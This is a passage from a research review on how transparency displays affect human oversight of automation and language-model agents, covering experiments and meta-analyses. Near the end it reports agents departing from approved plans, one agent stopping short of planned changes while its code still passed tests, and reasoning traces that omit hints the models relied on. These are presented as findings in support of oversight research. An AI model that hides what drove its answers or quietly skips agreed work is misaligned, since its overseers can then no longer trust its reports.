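People can skip written information or come back to it later, but spoken information takes up time whether or not they need it. *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency* (Bond, Glenister and colleagues, 2021) studied spoken reports in a fishing game based on the work of a US Navy patrol aircraft's crew. The 45 participants managed five drones. Two carried out spoken orders, such as dropping a line with a particular bait, and three reported on the size, pattern and movement of fish. A sea monster roamed the map and jammed nearby drones.

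The main difference between the three versions was how much the drones explained when something went wrong.

| Transparency | Report from a drone that cannot drop its line | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "Error" | A transcript without the speaker, place or time |
| Medium | "Error, Deployment" | The location of each transmission |
| High | "Error, Deployment, out of spotted bait" | Full information on what the drones had done and why |

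Even the fullest version mostly described status and causes, so the experiment offers little evidence about showing plans. Bond and colleagues found no significant effect of transparency on fishing performance or situation awareness, but participants reported a higher workload with high transparency than with low (p = .014), particularly in mental demand and time pressure. The researchers attribute this to a constant stream of long reports, which participants had to follow while waiting for a gap to give their own orders.

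The fuller reports may have helped a little. Participants with low transparency used more fishing supplies than the other groups, as might be expected, since they had to guess why a line would not drop. Those with high transparency caught no fish of the wrong kind. The tests on supplies are hard to rely on, though, because their degrees of freedom (between four and eight) suggest that the researchers compared averages for the five rounds of the game instead of individual participants.

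It is also unclear whether speech caused the higher workload. No group received the same reports in writing, so the amount of information may have been the cause. Skraaning and Jamieson's crews also had verbal reports, along with other additions to their displays, and their workload fell. How people spoke to the drones made a clearer difference than what they heard back. Participants who wrote their own command phrases scored 57% for fishing on average, compared with 39% for those who memorised set phrases. However, the researchers discarded the data of six people from the first group because of technical faults.

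### How much depends on the role

The best-supported difference between the roles is that reasons can improve decisions when people judge proposals, but mainly add to people's knowledge when they only watch. Several experiments with unmanned vehicles found better decisions, and the evidence covers more than one task and research group, although the hostile-ship experiment shows that the benefit is not universal. The claim about watchers is true almost by definition, because they have no decision to make.

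There is less evidence on supervisors. Two component-level experiments and the work with drones found benefits, so reasons and status information can clearly help people who have to step in. But three other findings each rest on a single experiment: that separate displays for plant-wide automation can make supervisors perform worse, that spoken reports increase workload, and that reasons slow down experienced navigators. On the last of these, the students in the replication by Stowers and colleagues were also slower with fuller displays.

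None of these experiments gave the same display to people in different roles. Comparing roles across experiments also means comparing students with professionals, robots with power plants, and a five-word reason with a whole extra screen. Results vary about as widely within a single role as between roles. Plant crews, for example, noticed more deviations in one set-up and fewer in another. A designer therefore learns little from knowing only that the operator will be supervising. It is more useful to know what the operator could do about each item on the display, and what they would have to stop watching to read it.

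## The average effect across studies

Results vary widely within a single role, and averaging across all the experiments may not settle the question. Several researchers have tried to estimate the average effect of transparency, and their conclusions range from a large benefit to no benefit that they could establish.

### How researchers calculate an average

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as the share of wrong plans rejected or the seconds taken to respond to an alarm. To combine the results, researchers convert each one into a standardized effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. The usual version is Cohen's d, and Hedges' g is the same measure with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

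A large effect size doesn't always mean a large practical benefit, especially if the participants all perform at a similar level. In the first 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, for example, the fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 92%. The standard deviation of students' hit rates was nine or ten percentage points, so the four-point gain is an effect size of about 0.4. If the students' scores had varied half as much, the same gain would have been an effect size of about 0.8.

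A random-effects average allows for the possibility that transparency really does help more in some experiments than in others. It gives each experiment this weight:

weight = 1/(v + τ²)

Here v is the experiment's sampling variance, which is smaller when there are more participants, and τ² is the variance of the true effects across experiments. Larger experiments get more weight, but if the true effects differ widely, even a very large experiment cannot dominate the average.

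The confidence interval around the average shows how precisely researchers have estimated it. Someone designing a new display has more use for the prediction interval, which is the range likely to contain the true effect in the next comparable system:

prediction interval = M ± t√(τ² + SE²)

M is the average effect, SE is its standard error, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of experiments. Suppose ten experiments give an average effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15, and the true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.69, so we can be fairly confident that the displays help on average. With t equal to 2.31, however, the prediction interval runs from −0.59 to 1.39. If the true effects follow a normal curve, about one display in six would make performance worse.

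### Three reviews of transparency

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments on safety-critical work published between 2000 and January 2021. They describe an overall trend in favour of transparency, although the results varied with the task and how the display presented the information. They could not calculate an average because some papers reported few or no statistics, so they recorded whether each experiment found an improvement, a decline or no effect.

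A tally like this can make consistent results look mixed. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and the smaller ones could easily have missed a real benefit. If transparency always had a medium effect (0.5) and every experiment compared two groups of 20 people, about six of the 17 experiments would show a statistically significant improvement and the other 11 would not.

The trend also comes mainly from participants who were not experts in the field. Twelve of the 17 experiments (71%) used such participants, typically students or local residents. Only four used experts, who were car drivers in two experiments and nuclear operators and airline pilots in the other two.

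Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found large average effects. Short gives the figures below. A negative effect on errors means that people made fewer errors, and dependence is how often people use the automation when it is available.

| Outcome | Overall | Routine tasks | When automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

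If these averages are right, a typical person with a more transparent display makes fewer errors than about 84% of people with a less transparent one. The vehicle experiments suggest a much smaller benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues chose the number of participants for their 2025 experiments by assuming an effect of 0.43 on accuracy, based on their earlier results.

The last column is the most relevant to catching an aid's mistakes, but its figure for errors seems to rest on little evidence. If the overall figure for errors is a weighted average of the other two, failures received only about a twentieth of the weight, compared with about a third in the overall figure for dependence. It is also odd that transparency made people depend much more on failing automation and yet make fewer errors. The two figures may come from different experiments, or people may have relied on parts of the automation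 that still worked. Until someone resolves this, the 0.44 reduction in errors is weak evidence that transparency helps people reject bad advice.

The third review, by Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, reached a more sceptical conclusion. In doctoral research completed in 2023, she found 46 eligible experiments, of which 30 measured task performance. She explains in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* that she grouped comparisons by whether the fuller display added one type of information, two types or more than two. Ten studies compared showing one type of information with not showing it. She writes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that these ten studies do not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average.

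This comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of adding one type of information to a plan-only display. It is only an approximation, because the sparser display could have shown no information about the automation in some comparisons and several types in others.

Her result also doesn't show that the average effect is zero. Ten experiments like those in the hypothetical example above would detect a true average benefit of 0.30 only about half the time. She couldn't learn much by dividing her ten studies into smaller groups either, because when she sorted them by the skill participants needed, eight fell into one category and one into each of the other two.

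### Why the reviews disagree

The reviews pooled different comparisons. Sargent and colleagues combined experiments that introduced transparency with experiments that increased it. Pharmer and colleagues, who share an author with that review, describe forms of transparency ranging from raw data to confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm worked. The ten studies in Rajabiyazdi's review each added a single type of information, which would probably help less than adding several at once.

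The effect a reviewer records can depend heavily on which displays they compare. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was about 18 percentage points higher with the fullest display than with the sparsest. Measured one addition at a time, the gain was 12 points for the reasons and six for the uncertainty.

The average effect also depends on which outcome the studies measure. Suppose a display makes operators accept correct advice 5 percentage points more often but reject wrong advice 10 points less often. Their accuracy rises by 3.5 points if the aid is right 90% of the time, but falls by one point if it is right only 60% of the time. Two reviews could therefore report different effects on accuracy because they covered aids of different reliability, even if the displays changed people's behaviour in the same way.

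Another possible cause is that a single experiment can contribute several effects. An experimenter might report accuracy, errors and response time for the same people, who will tend to do well or badly on all of them. If m effects each have variance v and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average is:

v[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m

With five effects and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their average is 0.84v. Treating the effects as independent would give 0.20v, making the standard error less than half its true size. This could make an uncertain benefit look statistically reliable. Counting correlated results separately is less likely to explain why Sargent and colleagues' average is so large, because it inflates the average only if the experiments with the largest benefits also contributed the most effects.

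Publication bias could inflate this average. If the true effect is 0.3 and an experiment compares two groups of 20 people, the difference must reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If journals published only the significant improvements, the published effects would average about 0.8. But Rajabiyazdi also relied largely on published articles, and had not yet assessed publication bias when she presented her results. Bias may have exaggerated both averages, so it could explain the difference between them only if it affected one set of experiments more than the other.

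Finally, the experiments covered different tasks. An average that combines results from students choosing between two vehicles and crews running a power plant may describe neither group. But the type of task does not explain all the differences in results. Skraaning and Jamieson used a nuclear-plant simulator in all three of their experiments, yet found benefits in two and failed to replicate them in the third.

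### Six experiments on one task

Tatasciore and colleagues largely avoided the problem of differing tasks by taking a random-effects average of six of their own experiments. All six used the same two-vehicle task, or one very similar to it, and compared the team's standard "low" and "high" transparency displays.

| Outcome | Average effect of the fuller display |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher |
| Correct rejection rate | No significant change |
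| Sensitivity (d′) | Higher |
| Tendency to agree with the aid | Stronger |
| Time to make correct decisions | Shorter |
| Workload | Lower |
| Trust and usability | Higher |

Some of these averages use only four or five of the experiments. The researchers left one experiment out of the average for decision time because it varied how long participants had to decide. In another experiment, students saw both displays within the same block, so the researchers could not separate their workload and trust ratings by display.

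The team did this analysis after neither of its two latest experiments found a statistically significant overall effect on sensitivity. Four earlier experiments had all found that the fuller display increased it. The second of the two latest experiments was closer to the earlier work than its overall test (p = .07) suggests. That test covered three arrangements, including one in which students chose the display. When the researchers compared only the two fixed displays, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement in sensitivity excluded zero.

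The average is more credible because it includes both disappointing experiments. The researchers argue that an analysis like this should include all the results, because omitting null findings would exaggerate the benefit. Their average is therefore less vulnerable to selective publication than one drawn from the whole literature.

Six experiments by one team are a narrow basis for predicting what will happen elsewhere. The participants were novices who were still improving during the experiments, and in most of the experiments they had no other work to do. The average is a reasonable guide to what would happen if the team ran the task again with similar students, but a much weaker guide to what would happen on a ship's bridge.

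The pooled analysis also doesn't measure the gain over a plan-only display, because the sparser screen already showed how the aid weighted its criteria. The 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues started from a bare recommendation, and additional information improved accuracy by 0.50. A medium benefit therefore seems plausible for this task, but not one as large as Sargent and colleagues' average.

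### People working with AI systems

Meta-analyses of people working with AI usually address a different question. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. They distinguished augmentation, in which a person with AI outperforms a person alone, from synergy, in which the combination outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

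In the hostile-ship experiment by Patton and colleagues, people scored higher with the aid than alone but lower than the aid's own 87%, a result called augmentation without synergy. An explanation that raised their score from 75% to 80% would have been useful, even though they would still have scored lower than the aid.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) report in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence led to synergy. Because this finding comes from comparing experiments with different features, it is weaker evidence about explanations than an experiment that randomly assigns people to see the AI's answer with or without an explanation.

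Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same data to see whether learning the correct answer after each decision made a difference. The table gives their estimates of synergy with 95% credible intervals, which are ranges that probably contain the true value, given the data and the statistical model.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All effects | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
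| Effects with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Feedback was associated with a 0.60 improvement in synergy (0 to 0.94) when people had explanations, but made no clear difference when they didn't. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn when the AI is reliable. Someone who sees how each decision turned out can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong answers.

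The evidence for this is still thin. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback. The favourable estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without it, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly varied feedback, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers checked 12 other study characteristics, one at a time. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but an experiment would provide stronger evidence.

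If Berger and colleagues are right, the 2025 vehicle experiments may overestimate how much explanations help in real work, because students got feedback after every mission and real operators often would not.

The most recent meta-analysis appears more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, extracting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and this gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

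The association between explanations and larger gains doesn't show that the explanations caused those gains. The baseline was a person with no AI, so the gain includes the benefit of having the AI's answer. The AI also outperformed people by a wider margin in decision tasks than in creative ones. If explanations were more common in decision tasks, experiments with explanations would show larger gains even if nobody read the explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the association as a hypothesis to test and acknowledge that analyzing each feature separately cannot isolate its effect.

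The 2026 results are also hard to apply to the vehicle and ship experiments because the researchers excluded rule-based decision aids and systems that only simulated an AI, which together make up most of the aids used in transparency research. They also found signs that smaller studies tended to report larger benefits. Because AI agents did the screening and data extraction, errors at one stage could carry through to the averages. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves and used a different AI model for further checks, but they recommend larger independent audits.

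Even if the average gain of 0.53 is accurate, it is a poor forecast for any one system. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 93% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between effects rather than sampling error. If we roughly assume that a typical comparison had 50 people in each group, the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, and AI would have made people perform worse than they did alone in nearly a quarter of the comparisons.

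How much explanations help may depend partly on what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two studies of people making decisions with AI. In one, people tried to detect deceptive text, and all three types of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged the sentiment of a text. The explanations gave them little useful information that they didn't already have, so it isn't surprising that the explanations hardly helped.

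*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack. The designer of a plan-only display could find out which wrong recommendations operators accept, then add the information that would expose those errors.

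## Plans shown by AI agents built on language models

When a system writes a new plan for every task, it is harder to find out in advance which mistakes people accept. A language-model agent carries out multi-step tasks with software tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A coding agent asked to add a feature to a website might read the existing files, write a page of proposed changes, edit a dozen files and run tests. The operator, usually called the user, may see the plan before the agent starts, a log of its actions as it works, a summary of its reasoning, or only the finished code.

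Older decision aids named a vehicle or drew a route in a fixed format. An agent's plan is free text, so one plan may mix steps with reasons and forecasts while the next contains only steps. The agent's tasks are also longer, so it can go wrong in more places, and it may not follow its plan. Users can often edit the plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

### How current agents present plans

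Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it can read files and run commands but normally can't edit the source code until the user approves a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve the plan and let the agent carry it out, approve it but review each edit, or ask for changes. Users can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. If they let the agent carry out the plan without reviewing each edit, a second model usually reviews its actions instead, so the plan may be the last thing users check before the work is finished. xAI's *Plan Mode* documentation describes a similar preview and approval step for xAI's agent, which can also start planning on its own when a task looks ambiguous.

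Plans shown by AI agents often include more than a plan-only display would. An example plan in an Anthropic course lists the files that will change, the order of work, the risks, and the tests that will show whether the work succeeded. One of the risks, a connected system's limit on how many requests it will accept, is also a reason for part of the design. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) reports on 85 saved plan files found in a search of 36,710 GitHub projects. The files most often contained implementation steps, file locations and tests, but 78% of them came from a single project, so they may not be typical.

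There is little published data on how often users approve plans. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, cite an 82% approval rate for plans successfully generated by HULA, a coding system that requires engineers to approve its plan before it writes any code. This could mean that the plans were good or that the engineers didn't read them closely. Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed quickly through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or inspect the code later. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to keep pressing Enter.

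### When a plausible plan is wrong

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. Their analysis covers 248 people who worked online with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm and exchanging currency. The agent used the language model GPT-3.5 to write a numbered plan and then carry it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action. About half the participants could edit the plan, and the rest could not. Half of each group could correct or replace the agent's actions as it worked.

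All participants saw the plan and said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The researchers chose three tasks with correct plans and three with flawed ones. In the table, the trust figures cover the 127 people who could not edit the plan and are calculated from the paper's averages. The last column covers the 63 people who could not intervene at all.

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results without intervention |
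|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

At least 81% of people trusted each plan, although the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. According to He and colleagues, the plans may have been convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for.

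The researchers counted people's trust as calibrated if they trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. By this measure, 3% to 27% of people in each group had calibrated trust in the flawed plans, compared with 75% to 97% for the correct plans. The measure is somewhat unfair to people who trusted the flawed credit card plan, since that plan usually worked. It also gives too much credit to people who trusted the Japan trip plan, which counted as correct even though the agent nearly always failed.

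The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. The tutorial had explained this limit, but a participant who forgot it would have found nothing wrong with the plan, because it made sense as ordinary English. Participants who could edit the plan were able to split the step in two, but only 10% to 13% of them got the right result.

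In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It made this choice while carrying out the plan, so even a careful reader of the plan could not have caught the mistake. People who could correct individual actions but not the plan had a success rate of 23%. Across the whole experiment, about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result.

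Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and they sometimes made good plans worse. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded 75% to 82% of the time for people who could edit the plan and 89% to 95% of the time for those who couldn't. Editing a good plan into a bad one resembles disuse, the rejection of correct advice, although the user may think they are improving the plan. Averaged over the six tasks, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56% and did not differ significantly.

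### Logs and summaries of an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, measured how well people find an agent's errors after it has finished. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

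In one study, participants judged an AI agent's finished answers using three kinds of summary, with the full log also available. They identified 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

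People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart might show the agent opening a museum's website, finding the ticket prices and adding them up. These steps are sensible, but the flowchart would look the same if the agent misread a price. The list of assumptions could reveal other mistakes, such as wrongly assuming that a visitor qualified for a discount.

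The researchers then compared Magentic-UI's log alone with a version that added the checklist, the assumptions and links to the evidence. Each participant judged two correct and two wrong answers with each version. Accuracy was 77% with the additions and 73% without them. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, so the small gain came entirely from correct answers. Participants wrongly rejected two of the 24 correct answers with the log alone and none with the additions.

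The additions also seem to have made people more confident in their mistakes. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the additions and 3.6 without them. This may be partly because the researchers put a green tick next to a requirement on the checklist if the agent's log recorded it as met, even when it wasn't. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the additions and 271 seconds without them, but with so few answers this difference could be due to chance.

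### Reasoning traces

Many language models also generate a reasoning trace, text that works towards an answer before the model gives it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces help people judge answers they can't easily check. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers. The d′ values are calculated from the group averages.

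| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

People shown the full trace had the same overall accuracy (60%) as people shown the arguments for and against the answer, and a similar d′, so the results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With the full trace, people accepted more correct answers and the same share of wrong ones, much like students with the fuller display in the two-vehicle task. The arguments for and against may have led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but the drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance, because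 each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times.

People's opinions of the explanations were again unreliable. They were most likely to say that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They were least likely to say this about the trace, the only explanation the AI itself produced while working on the question.

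People who already agree with an answer may also read the reasoning less critically. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in written reasoning and found that people who agreed with a model's answer and trusted it more were less likely to detect the errors. This is a correlation, so it could also mean that people who noticed an error then stopped agreeing.

### Reviewing the work of coding agents

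Developers can check code directly, but they may stop once it passes a test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the basic checks but contained a defect. Participants knew that the checks did not cover every requirement, and they could read, run and edit the code. They fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

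Seeing a failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had included an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. This fits the idea that people check more when they think an error is likely, though the numbers are small. All participants used the same interface, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plan or an explanation would have helped.

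Felder and colleagues varied what developers saw by having each of 16 developers review one plan in the ordinary plan mode of a coding agent (Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex) and another in a system called Waypoint. Waypoint's plans label the agent's assumptions and the evidence for them, explain its main decisions, and list checks that the finished code should pass. Developers can also comment on individual parts of a Waypoint plan, so the two conditions differed in interface as well as content.

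| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Questions, requests and other comments | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Developers engaged more with the substance of the plan in Waypoint, but they scored no better on a short comprehension quiz. Their greater willingness to let the agent proceed may therefore not reflect better understanding. The researchers planted no errors in the plans, so the experiment can't show whether developers would catch more errors in Waypoint.

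The study by Felder and colleagues also can't show whether reviewing the plans improved the software. Agents carried out all 32 approved plans and wrote another 16 programs without any plan, and every program passed the researchers' tests.

### Whether the display matches what the agent does

A plan or an explanation can help the user only if it matches what the system does. In most of the vehicle experiments, the researchers built the display and the aid together, so the reasons on the screen were the aid's real reasons. The plan an agent shows may not match what it does. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 attempts by coding agents to solve programming problems, in which the agents often departed from the plans they had been told to follow. Suitable plans improved the agents' results, but poor plans led to worse results than having no plan.

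In their own experiment, Felder and colleagues checked whether the agents carried out the changes that developers had added to the plans. The agents carried out 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 in ordinary plan mode. Waypoint also instructs the agent to check its work against the plan and record the evidence, which probably explains the difference better than how the plan looked to the developer. In one run in ordinary plan mode, the agent stopped before making the planned web and mobile changes, but its code passed all the researchers' tests.

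Departing from a plan can be sensible if the agent discovers that the plan won't work. Either way, the user can detect the departure by comparing the plan with the changed files. It is much harder to check whether the agent's stated reasons were its real ones.

Researchers have tested whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by slipping a hint about the answer into the question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and an honest explanation should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason step by step mentioned a hint less than 20% of the time when they had relied on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model's reasoning appears faithful but leaves out a key factor, making the model hard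 to monitor.

Reasoning that is not faithful can still be useful. A user can judge whether an answer is right by checking whether the argument for it is sound, however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more when the user wants to predict the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent says it chose a supplier on price, but it actually took the first search result. The choice may be fine, but a user who believes the explanation will wrongly expect the agent to compare prices next time.

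### What older experiments can add

None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing people only an agent's plan. Everyone in He and colleagues' experiment saw the plan, Felder and colleagues compared two kinds of plan, and the other studies asked people to judge answers or finished work. A direct test would use an agent whose plans sometimes contain known errors and randomly assign people to see no plan, only the steps, or the same steps with reasons. Researchers could build on *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), which asked people to repair plans that could contain different kinds of error.

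Until someone runs such a test, the older experiments are the best guide to what a plan alone leaves out. A student who saw only a vehicle's name couldn't tell that the aid had missed some traffic. Similarly, a user who reads "find the ticket price" can't tell that the agent will look at the wrong day.

Adding reasons to a plan may also help users of these agents, at least when the user knows something the agent does not. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, students who saw the aid's reasons could notice that it had overlooked new intelligence. A practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues described a coding plan that could not work because of a network restriction documented only in another team's wiki. If the plan had included the agent's assumptions about the network, a colleague who knew of the restriction could have objected before the agent wrote any code.

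The size of the benefit is unlikely to carry over so well. Students in the two-vehicle task had a short display and one right answer to look for. An agent's plan can run to several pages, and its users may disagree about which result is correct. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to compare the cost of aquarium tickets with that of an annual pass, three participants noticed that ticket prices varied from day to day but disagreed about which prices the agent should use: the average, the highest, or only those for weekends.
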